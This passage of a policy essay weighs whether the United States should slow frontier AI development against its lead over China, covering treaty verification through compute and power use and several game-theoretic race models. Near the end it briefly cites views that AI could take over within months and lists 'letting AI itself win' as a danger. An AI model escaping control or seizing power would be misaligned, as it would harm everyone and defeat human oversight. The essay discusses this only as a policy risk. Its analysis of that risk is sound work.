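People who want a slowdown disagree about how much the United States should do before China agrees to anything. Amodei would start in the United States, then bring together companies in democratic countries, and then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", though these steps can overlap. He argues that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

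A year or two is longer than any recent estimate of the American lead. Those estimates range from about two months to ten. The United States could slow down for that long and stay ahead only if export controls lengthened its lead or China slowed down too. Amodei relies mainly on export controls. Chan thinks they slow China in the near term but may speed up its chip industry later.

The AI Futures Project believes the world needs many years to learn how to build superintelligent AI safely, so Lifland thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. The group would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume research, going as slowly as it could without losing its lead while also trying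 to slow China down.

A pause would be a more convincing signal than a speech because it would cost American companies a lot of money. It would also use up part of America's lead before anyone knew whether the talks would succeed. Preparing to slow China down as a fallback might persuade Beijing that the offer to negotiate was a trick. Much therefore depends on how quickly American officials could tell whether China was negotiating seriously or stalling.

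Others doubt that countries could negotiate a general slowdown. *The Complex Landscape of AI Development* (2026) reports one academic's view that governments may support curbs on AI-enabled biological weapons, but that slowing AI as a whole is a zero-sum problem because countries want the growth and jobs AI could bring. Another expert quoted in the paper says that Cold War treaties involved only states, while an AI agreement would also have to satisfy companies. Trump told the United Nations that his administration rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI, so better inspections alone would not win him over.

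### Whether anyone could check

Arms control treaties have both succeeded and failed. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 let American and Soviet inspectors visit each other's missile sites, and the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built a huge weapons programme after signing it. Missiles are easier to inspect for than biological weapons because inspectors can count them, while a laboratory that makes weapons can look much like one that makes vaccines.

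AI resembles missiles in one respect, which is that large training runs would probably be hard to hide, because they need many chips and a great deal of electricity. A developer that wanted to perform 10²⁷ operations in 100 days would need about 234,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at half their peak speed. If each chip drew 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling, the site would use about 350 megawatts, as much as a medium-sized power station produces. Satellites and electricity records would probably reveal such a site.

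A run of 10²⁶ operations over the same period would need only about 35 megawatts, about what many ordinary data centres use. According to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations than that. A government could also spread the work over more time, or claim that chips used for training were serving customers. Inspectors would have to see what the chips inside the buildings were doing, and even then they would miss better algorithms, which researchers can develop on much smaller machines.

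Amodei thinks embedded evaluators are the key to verifying any promise to slow down. They could check an American company for an American agency. It is much harder to imagine Washington admitting Chinese evaluators to Anthropic, or Beijing admitting Americans to DeepSeek, because an inspector who understood enough to detect cheating might also learn how to build a better model. The two governments might accept inspectors from a neutral body, or devices that report how heavily a chip is being used without revealing the program it runs. Both governments would still need a good estimate of how many chips each country had, which smuggling already makes difficult.

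One undetected project could defeat the purpose of a complete halt, while a modest slowdown could tolerate some cheating if the cheater gained only a few weeks. The claim that verification is impossible is therefore a stronger objection to the agreement the AI Futures Project wants than to a short common waiting period, though a short wait is also easier to break undetected.

Some cooperation needs hardly any verification. Chan suggests common safety protocols and shared warnings about suspicious use, because a capable criminal could divide a task between American and Chinese models so that neither company saw all of it. Each country would be safer if its own developers learned to recognise such requests, even if the other country did less than it promised.

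## Weighing delay, lead and danger together

Anyone judging a rule has to consider the delay it causes together with the length of the lead, the rival's likely response and the danger the rule is meant to reduce. Game theorists have built models of technology races that combine several of these factors. The theorists choose the numbers themselves, so the models can't forecast what companies or governments will do, but working through one shows which assumptions its conclusion depends on.

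### A race in which carelessness is faster

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) deals most directly with over-regulation. It uses the race model from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), in which two developers compete for a prize so large that income from earlier products hardly matters. A developer that takes safety precautions works at speed 1. One that skips them works at a speed *s* greater than 1, but with probability *p* it suffers a disaster and loses everything it has won. If both finish together, they split the prize.

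Payoffs in the model are earnings per unit of time, so finishing 50% faster makes the prize worth 50% more. If the whole prize is worth 1 at the safe speed, each developer can expect the following.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Careful developer gets | ½ | 0 |
| Careless developer gets | (1 − *p*)*s* | (1 − *p*)*s*/2 |

Two careful developers get ½ each, and two careless ones get (1 − *p*)*s*/2 each. Safety is therefore better for the group if 1 > (1 − *p*)*s*, which rearranges to *p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

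Safety may still not prevail, because a careless developer takes the whole prize from a careful one. In the model, developers tend to copy whoever is doing better. If a developer is equally likely to meet either kind of rival, safety spreads only if ½ + 0 > (1 − *p*)*s* + (1 − *p*)*s*/2, which simplifies to *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

With *s* = 1.5, the two limits are 0.33 and 0.78, which create three zones.

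| Chance of disaster | Better for the group | What developers do without a rule | Example: both careless, compared with both careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Speed | Skip precautions | 35% more at *p* = 0.1 |
| 0.33 to 0.78 | Safety | Skip precautions | 25% less at *p* = 0.5 |
| Above 0.78 | Safety | Take precautions | 85% less at *p* = 0.9 |

A rule improves the result only in the middle zone, where developers who follow their own interests all end up worse off. Suppose a regulator cuts every careless developer's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, so that everyone starts taking precautions. In the high-risk zone this changes nothing. In the low-risk zone, at *p* = 0.1, the developers lose the 35% they would have gained from speed, which is what Han and colleagues mean by over-regulation. A regulator that knew *p* and *s* could leave low-risk races alone, but nobody knows them early in a technology's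 development, and by the time people do, the technology may be hard to control.

Their alternative is a voluntary pledge, made before the race, to take precautions. It takes effect only if both developers make it, and only a developer that pledges and then cheats is penalized, either by its rival or by an institution. A developer that refuses to pledge may cut corners freely, but then its rival will too, so each gets (1 − *p*)*s*/2. If both pledge and keep their word, each gets ½. Leaving aside the small cost of making the pledge, developers do better by agreeing whenever *p* > 1 − 1/*s*. This is exactly when safety is better for the group, so the regulator doesn't have to know the risk.

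For the commitments to work well, punishment must slow a cheat much more than it slows the punisher. In one simulation where they do, the punisher's speed falls from 1 to 0.7 and the cheat's from 1.5 to 0.5. When punishment slows both equally, some cheats survive. Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, compares the commitments with having no penalties and with penalising all careless behaviour. Only the commitments reduce carelessness in the middle zone without suppressing it in the low-risk zone.

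### When the assumptions fail

The low-risk zone exists because speed is worth so much in the model. If developers can win the prize only once, and winning it somewhat later makes little difference, *s* drops out of the calculation. Precautions are then better for the group at any risk above zero, but developers take them voluntarily only if *p* is above two-thirds. This version seems closer to a race for lasting dominance. A race for new medicines is more like the original model, because patients lose something with every month of delay.

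Most safety rules would also give up much less than a 50% speed advantage. For a rule that slowed development by 2%, *s* would be about 1.02 and the limits about 0.02 and 0.67, so the rule would be over-regulation only if the risk were below 2%.

The most serious problem with applying the model to frontier AI is that a disaster in it harms only the developer who took the risk. Han and colleagues tested a version in which the careful developer is harmed too, and neither limit changed, because a careful developer racing a careless one has almost nothing to lose. But they capped the losses at what the developers had earned, whereas an AI accident could hurt millions of people outside the race.

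Suppose a disaster also does outsiders damage worth *h* times the prize. When that damage is counted, safety is better if *p* > (1 − 1/*s*)/(1 + *h*). With *s* = 1.5 and *h* = 10, the threshold falls from 0.33 to 0.03. The developers' incentives don't change, so they still won't pledge unless *p* is above 0.33. If the risk is between 3% and 33%, society needs precautions that no developer will volunteer for, so a compulsory rule for everyone is the better choice. Making developers liable for the damage would help, but only up to the value of what they own.

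The model also assumes that a regulator can reach every developer. If it can slow only one of the two, the other takes the whole prize, and the chance of a disaster is the same as if both had been careless. The rule then changes who wins without making anyone safer, which is the strongest case for the race claim. However, the model assumes that both start level. At *s* = 1.5, a leader that has covered more than a third of the course when its rival starts will win even at the safe speed. Whether a one-sided rule is self-defeating therefore depends on the size of the lead.

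Finally, pledges need enforcement. Without a penalty, cheating on a careful partner is as advantageous as it was before the pledge, so the upper limit returns to 0.78 and pledges achieve nothing in the middle zone. The White House Accord is a pledge without a penalty. Penalties also depend on someone noticing the breach, and some of the incidents of 2026 took months to become known. A government that favors voluntary commitments should therefore focus on inspection and penalties.

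The United States has about five frontier developers. With five teams, Han and colleagues find that the lower limit stays at 0.33 but the upper one rises to 0.94, because at least one team is more likely to cut corners and win. But if the prize is so distant that developers depend mainly on income from current products, careful developers usually prevail without help. Frontier companies earn billions from current products but also spend heavily in the hope of much larger gains, so it is unclear which case fits them.

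### Models with competing states

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, let each team choose any level of precaution, from none to complete safety. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A disaster is equally bad for everyone. Unlike teams in the other model, these teams can also care who wins, and "enmity", *e*, measures how much. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind losing, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

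If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, the chance of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if that is negative. Here *n* is the number of teams, *µ* measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking, and *e* is the teams' enmity, which equals 1 when they hate losing as much as a disaster. With *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams face a 50% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity lowers that chance to zero for two teams, but five teams would still face a 60% chance.

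If the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's level of safety is its lead divided by *e*, up to complete safety. A lead of 0.3 gives a 70% chance of disaster at *e* = 1 and 40% at *e* = 0.5. A lead is therefore useful partly because it lets the leader take more precautions, as Amodei hopes to do. But if two fully hostile teams know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster in this model rises from 50% to 67%. The model doesn't include treaties, though, and two governments could hardly negotiate or verify one without some of that information.

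Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker result for two states that are already racing. Let *V* be the value of winning, *I* the cost of deploying the system, *π* the chance that it is safe, and *D* each state's loss in a catastrophe. If the winner takes everything, deploying first is worth *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*, and losing is worth −(1 − *π*)*D*. The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both cases, so it cancels when a state compares them, and the state deploys as soon as *πV* exceeds *I*.

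With *π* = 0.8, *I* = 1 and *D* = 20, a state deploys once *V* passes 1.25, although deployment has a positive expected value only when *V* is above 6.25. Tan calls the range between these two figures the "suicide region". Doubling *D* to 40 raises the upper figure to 11.25 but leaves the lower one at 1.25, so a worse catastrophe widens the region without deterring any state from deploying.

The cancellation occurs only if a rival is ready to deploy an equally dangerous system at the same moment. If the rival is months away, the leader can use the time to make its system safer, and waiting reduces the chance of catastrophe. In Tan's own model, safety improves with research time. His result is therefore a strong warning about nearly level races, but it gives a country with a clear lead little reason to avoid a short wait.

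Tan also shows how fear of a catastrophe can speed up a race. A state that thinks its own system is safer than its rival's has an extra reason to deploy first, worth *D* times the difference between the two systems' chances of being safe. With *D* = 20 and a difference of ten percentage points, this "saviour premium" is 2, twice the cost of deploying. American developers who worry about weak safeguards on Chinese models may feel a similar pressure to deploy first, and so may Chinese developers who worry about the attack on Hugging Face.

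Tan proposes liability for unsafe deployment and an agreement to share the prize. In the example with *D* = 20, promising the loser about 44% of the prize would close the suicide region. Governments could hold their own companies liable, but no court could hold the United States or China liable. Sharing the prize would need a treaty that both sides trusted, but they are racing because they don't trust each other.

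*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) is more hopeful. It models two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A joint pause removes the danger, but if a state races and wins, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe. The result depends on *C*. In a winner-takes-all race, *C* is how much worse a catastrophe is than losing, divided by how much better winning is than losing.

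With two equally capable states and little uncertainty about the technology, the formulas give limits of about 1.6 and 8.9. Both states race below the lower limit, and each pauses above the upper one whatever the other does. In between, both would rather pause together, but each will race if it expects the other to. Two governments that think a catastrophe is five times as bad as losing, by this measure, could therefore keep an agreement or end up in a race, depending on how much they trust each other.

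The limits change if one state is clearly ahead. A leader with an 88% chance of winning when both states behave alike will pause on its own once *C* passes about 1.4. Its rival will join only above about 3.6, because a country that is behind has less to lose by racing. Between those values, the leader pauses and the rival races, which is a risk for the AI Futures Project's plan to pause first and negotiate afterwards.

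Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence in October 2025. The paper argues that governments' fear of losing control has been growing since 2023, and that a joint pause may therefore be closer to their interests than people assume. Its evidence is mostly petitions, polls and new safety institutes, which are weak signs of what the leaders of two rival powers would give up. Since then, governments have asked less of companies at their AI summits. The model also treats the decision as a single choice between racing and stopping, while most proposed rules fall in between.

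A simpler example shows how much these games depend on their authors' estimates. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives each country 5 points if both show restraint. If only one races, the racing country gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Each country does best to show restraint if the other does, so trust is the main obstacle. But the paper first values joint restraint at 3, no better than racing alone, and raises it to 5 only after counting the benefits of cooperation and deterrence. Someone who doubts that cooperation would reduce the risks has no reason to accept that increase.

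### Applying this to a 60 to 90 day wait

None of these models measures the lead in months, which is how people argue about the waiting period. A simple sum can do this:

Remaining lead = *L* − *d*(1 − *k*)

*L* is the lead before the rule, *d* is the delay to the leader, and *k* is the share of that delay passed on to the follower. *k* is 0 if the follower carries on at full speed and 1 if it slows as much as the leader.

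In the AI Futures Project's model, a wait of 60 to 90 days causes a delay, *d*, of roughly two to five months, depending on the milestone. Recent measurements of the lead, *L*, range from about two to ten months. Nobody has measured *k*, which depends on how much Chinese developers rely on American models. The table is an illustration, not a forecast, and uses a delay of four months, close to Gould and Bostock's 126 days for superintelligence.

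| Lead before the rule | *k* = 0 | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 month behind | 1 month ahead | 3 months ahead |
| 6 months | 2 months ahead | 4 months ahead | 6 months ahead |
| 10 months | 6 months ahead | 8 months ahead | 10 months ahead |

If the lead is six months and *k* = 0.5, American developers stay four months ahead, but if the lead is three months and *k* = 0, the rival ends up a month ahead. Two people can therefore agree about how long a rule would delay American developers, yet one may think it harmless and the other disastrous.

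The lead, *L*, matters most. Using its highest measurement instead of its lowest changes the answer by eight months. Raising *k* from 0 to 1 changes it by four months if the delay, *d*, is four months. Raising *d* from two months to five changes it by three months if the rival doesn't slow down at all (*k* = 0), and by 1.5 months if *k* is 0.5. Better evidence about the lead and how China makes its progress would therefore help more than better estimates of the delay.

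*L* also has to be the lead at the milestone in question, which may differ from today's lead. By the rough estimate used earlier, halving China's computing power would add four to seven months to the lead, turning the one-month deficit in the table into a lead of three to six months.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) points out that espionage might let rivals keep pace with an American project to build superintelligence, in which case *k* is high. The rule's wording also matters. If Chinese companies could use a new model for research during the wait but its developer could not, *k* could fall below zero. At *k* = −0.25, a six-month lead would shrink to one month.

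A short delay limits both the benefits and the drawbacks of waiting. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not provide the extra year or two he hopes for.

### Being overtaken compared with an accident

Even a rule that loses the lead may be worth having if it prevents something worse. Suppose the rule increases the chance that a rival overtakes by *q* and reduces the chance of a serious accident by *r*. If being overtaken is *e* times as bad as the accident, the rule does more good than harm when *r* > *e* × *q*, leaving aside its other drawbacks. This *e* is similar to the enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

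Suppose the lead is equally likely to be three, six or nine months, *k* is equally likely to be 0 or 0.5, and *d* is four months. The rival overtakes in one of the six combinations, so *q* is about 17 percentage points. Someone who thinks being overtaken is as bad as the accident should want the rule to cut the chance of an accident by at least 17 points. The required cut falls to about 8 points for someone who thinks being overtaken is half as bad, and to less than 2 for someone who thinks it is a tenth as bad.

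The value of *e* depends on which accident people have in mind. Being overtaken might well be worse than a botnet that does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, because the world would recover from the botnet. That would put *e* above 1, a case that Armstrong and colleagues leave out. Hardly anyone would say that being overtaken is worse than human extinction. Two people with the same values can therefore disagree about *e* because one is thinking of a botnet and the other of extinction.

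The harm of being overtaken is just as unclear. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but argues that the danger of a Chinese lead is "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which abilities the lead would cover, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would result in military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter.

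Falling a month behind would not necessarily mean permanent defeat. If there were a one in four chance that it led to lasting domination, *q* in the example would drop from 17 points to about 4. The threshold for keeping a joint pause also falls in Roussel and colleagues' formulas. If losing the race leaves a country worse off by 70% of the value of winning, rather than all of it, two equal states keep a joint pause once the harm from a catastrophe exceeds about 0.8 times the value of a safe win, down from 1.6.

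On the other hand, a month's lead might be worth much more near the point where AI automates AI research, since a small lead could then grow quickly. A rival that took the lead might also be more careless, which would raise the chance of an accident. That increase has to be subtracted from *r* before the two sides are compared.

Widening the American lead could make losing the race less likely but war more likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists three dangers for the United States: losing the race, provoking a war that might turn nuclear, and letting AI itself win. *The Manhattan Trap* describes a war game in which the runners-up in a race to superintelligence regularly ended up in direct military conflict. A war game is weak evidence, but a government that expected permanent subordination would have a reason to strike first.

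### How the main camps fill in the numbers

Few people in the dispute state their inputs, but their arguments imply them fairly clearly.

| Camp | Lead | Delay it has in mind | Share passed on to China | Worse outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents of strict rules, such as Sacks | Six to nine months, and easy to lose | Likely to grow once regulators have the power | Little or none | Being overtaken |
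| Supporters of pacing, such as Amodei | Several months, which chip controls can extend | Months at first, perhaps a year or two in all | Some, if talks succeed | Both are unacceptable |
| Supporters of a pause, such as Lifland | Much too short to make AI safe | Many years | Most of it, by treaty | An uncontrolled AI |

Sacks's figure does not by itself support the race claim against a 60-day wait. With a lead of six to nine months, the United States would stay two to five months ahead after a four-month delay, even if China did not slow down. His side has a better argument that the wait might grow. Amodei would let an agency lengthen it "substantially", and if that raised the delay to eight months, a country with a six-month lead would fall two months behind. Congress could meet this objection by capping the wait or requiring a fresh vote to extend it.

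Opponents have a stronger case against a complete halt. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, whom Roussel and colleagues quote, wrote that a moratorium on superintelligence would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Leicht (2026) is open to slowing down, but in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* he also calls it a blunder to halt and then restart from a worse position. He prefers to go faster when security is keeping up and slower when it isn't, though he admits that nobody has settled what this would mean in practice.

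Amodei's position on the value judgement is the hardest to place, because he says that building AI too fast is "reckless" and that leaving it to authoritarian powers is also unacceptable. He can hold both views as long as the lead covers the delay. With a six-month lead, *k* would have to be at least 0.5 for a one-year delay and at least 0.75 for a two-year delay. If he could not get that from China or make up the difference with chip controls, he would have to choose between the two dangers.

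According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. If he is right, waiting would help only a little, because it would postpone the full automation of AI research by two months.

If the slowdown that Lifland's group wants lasted three years, China would have to accept at least five-sixths of the delay for a six-month lead to survive. No realistic export control could make up for Chinese developers working at full speed for that long, so the group's plan depends on a treaty.
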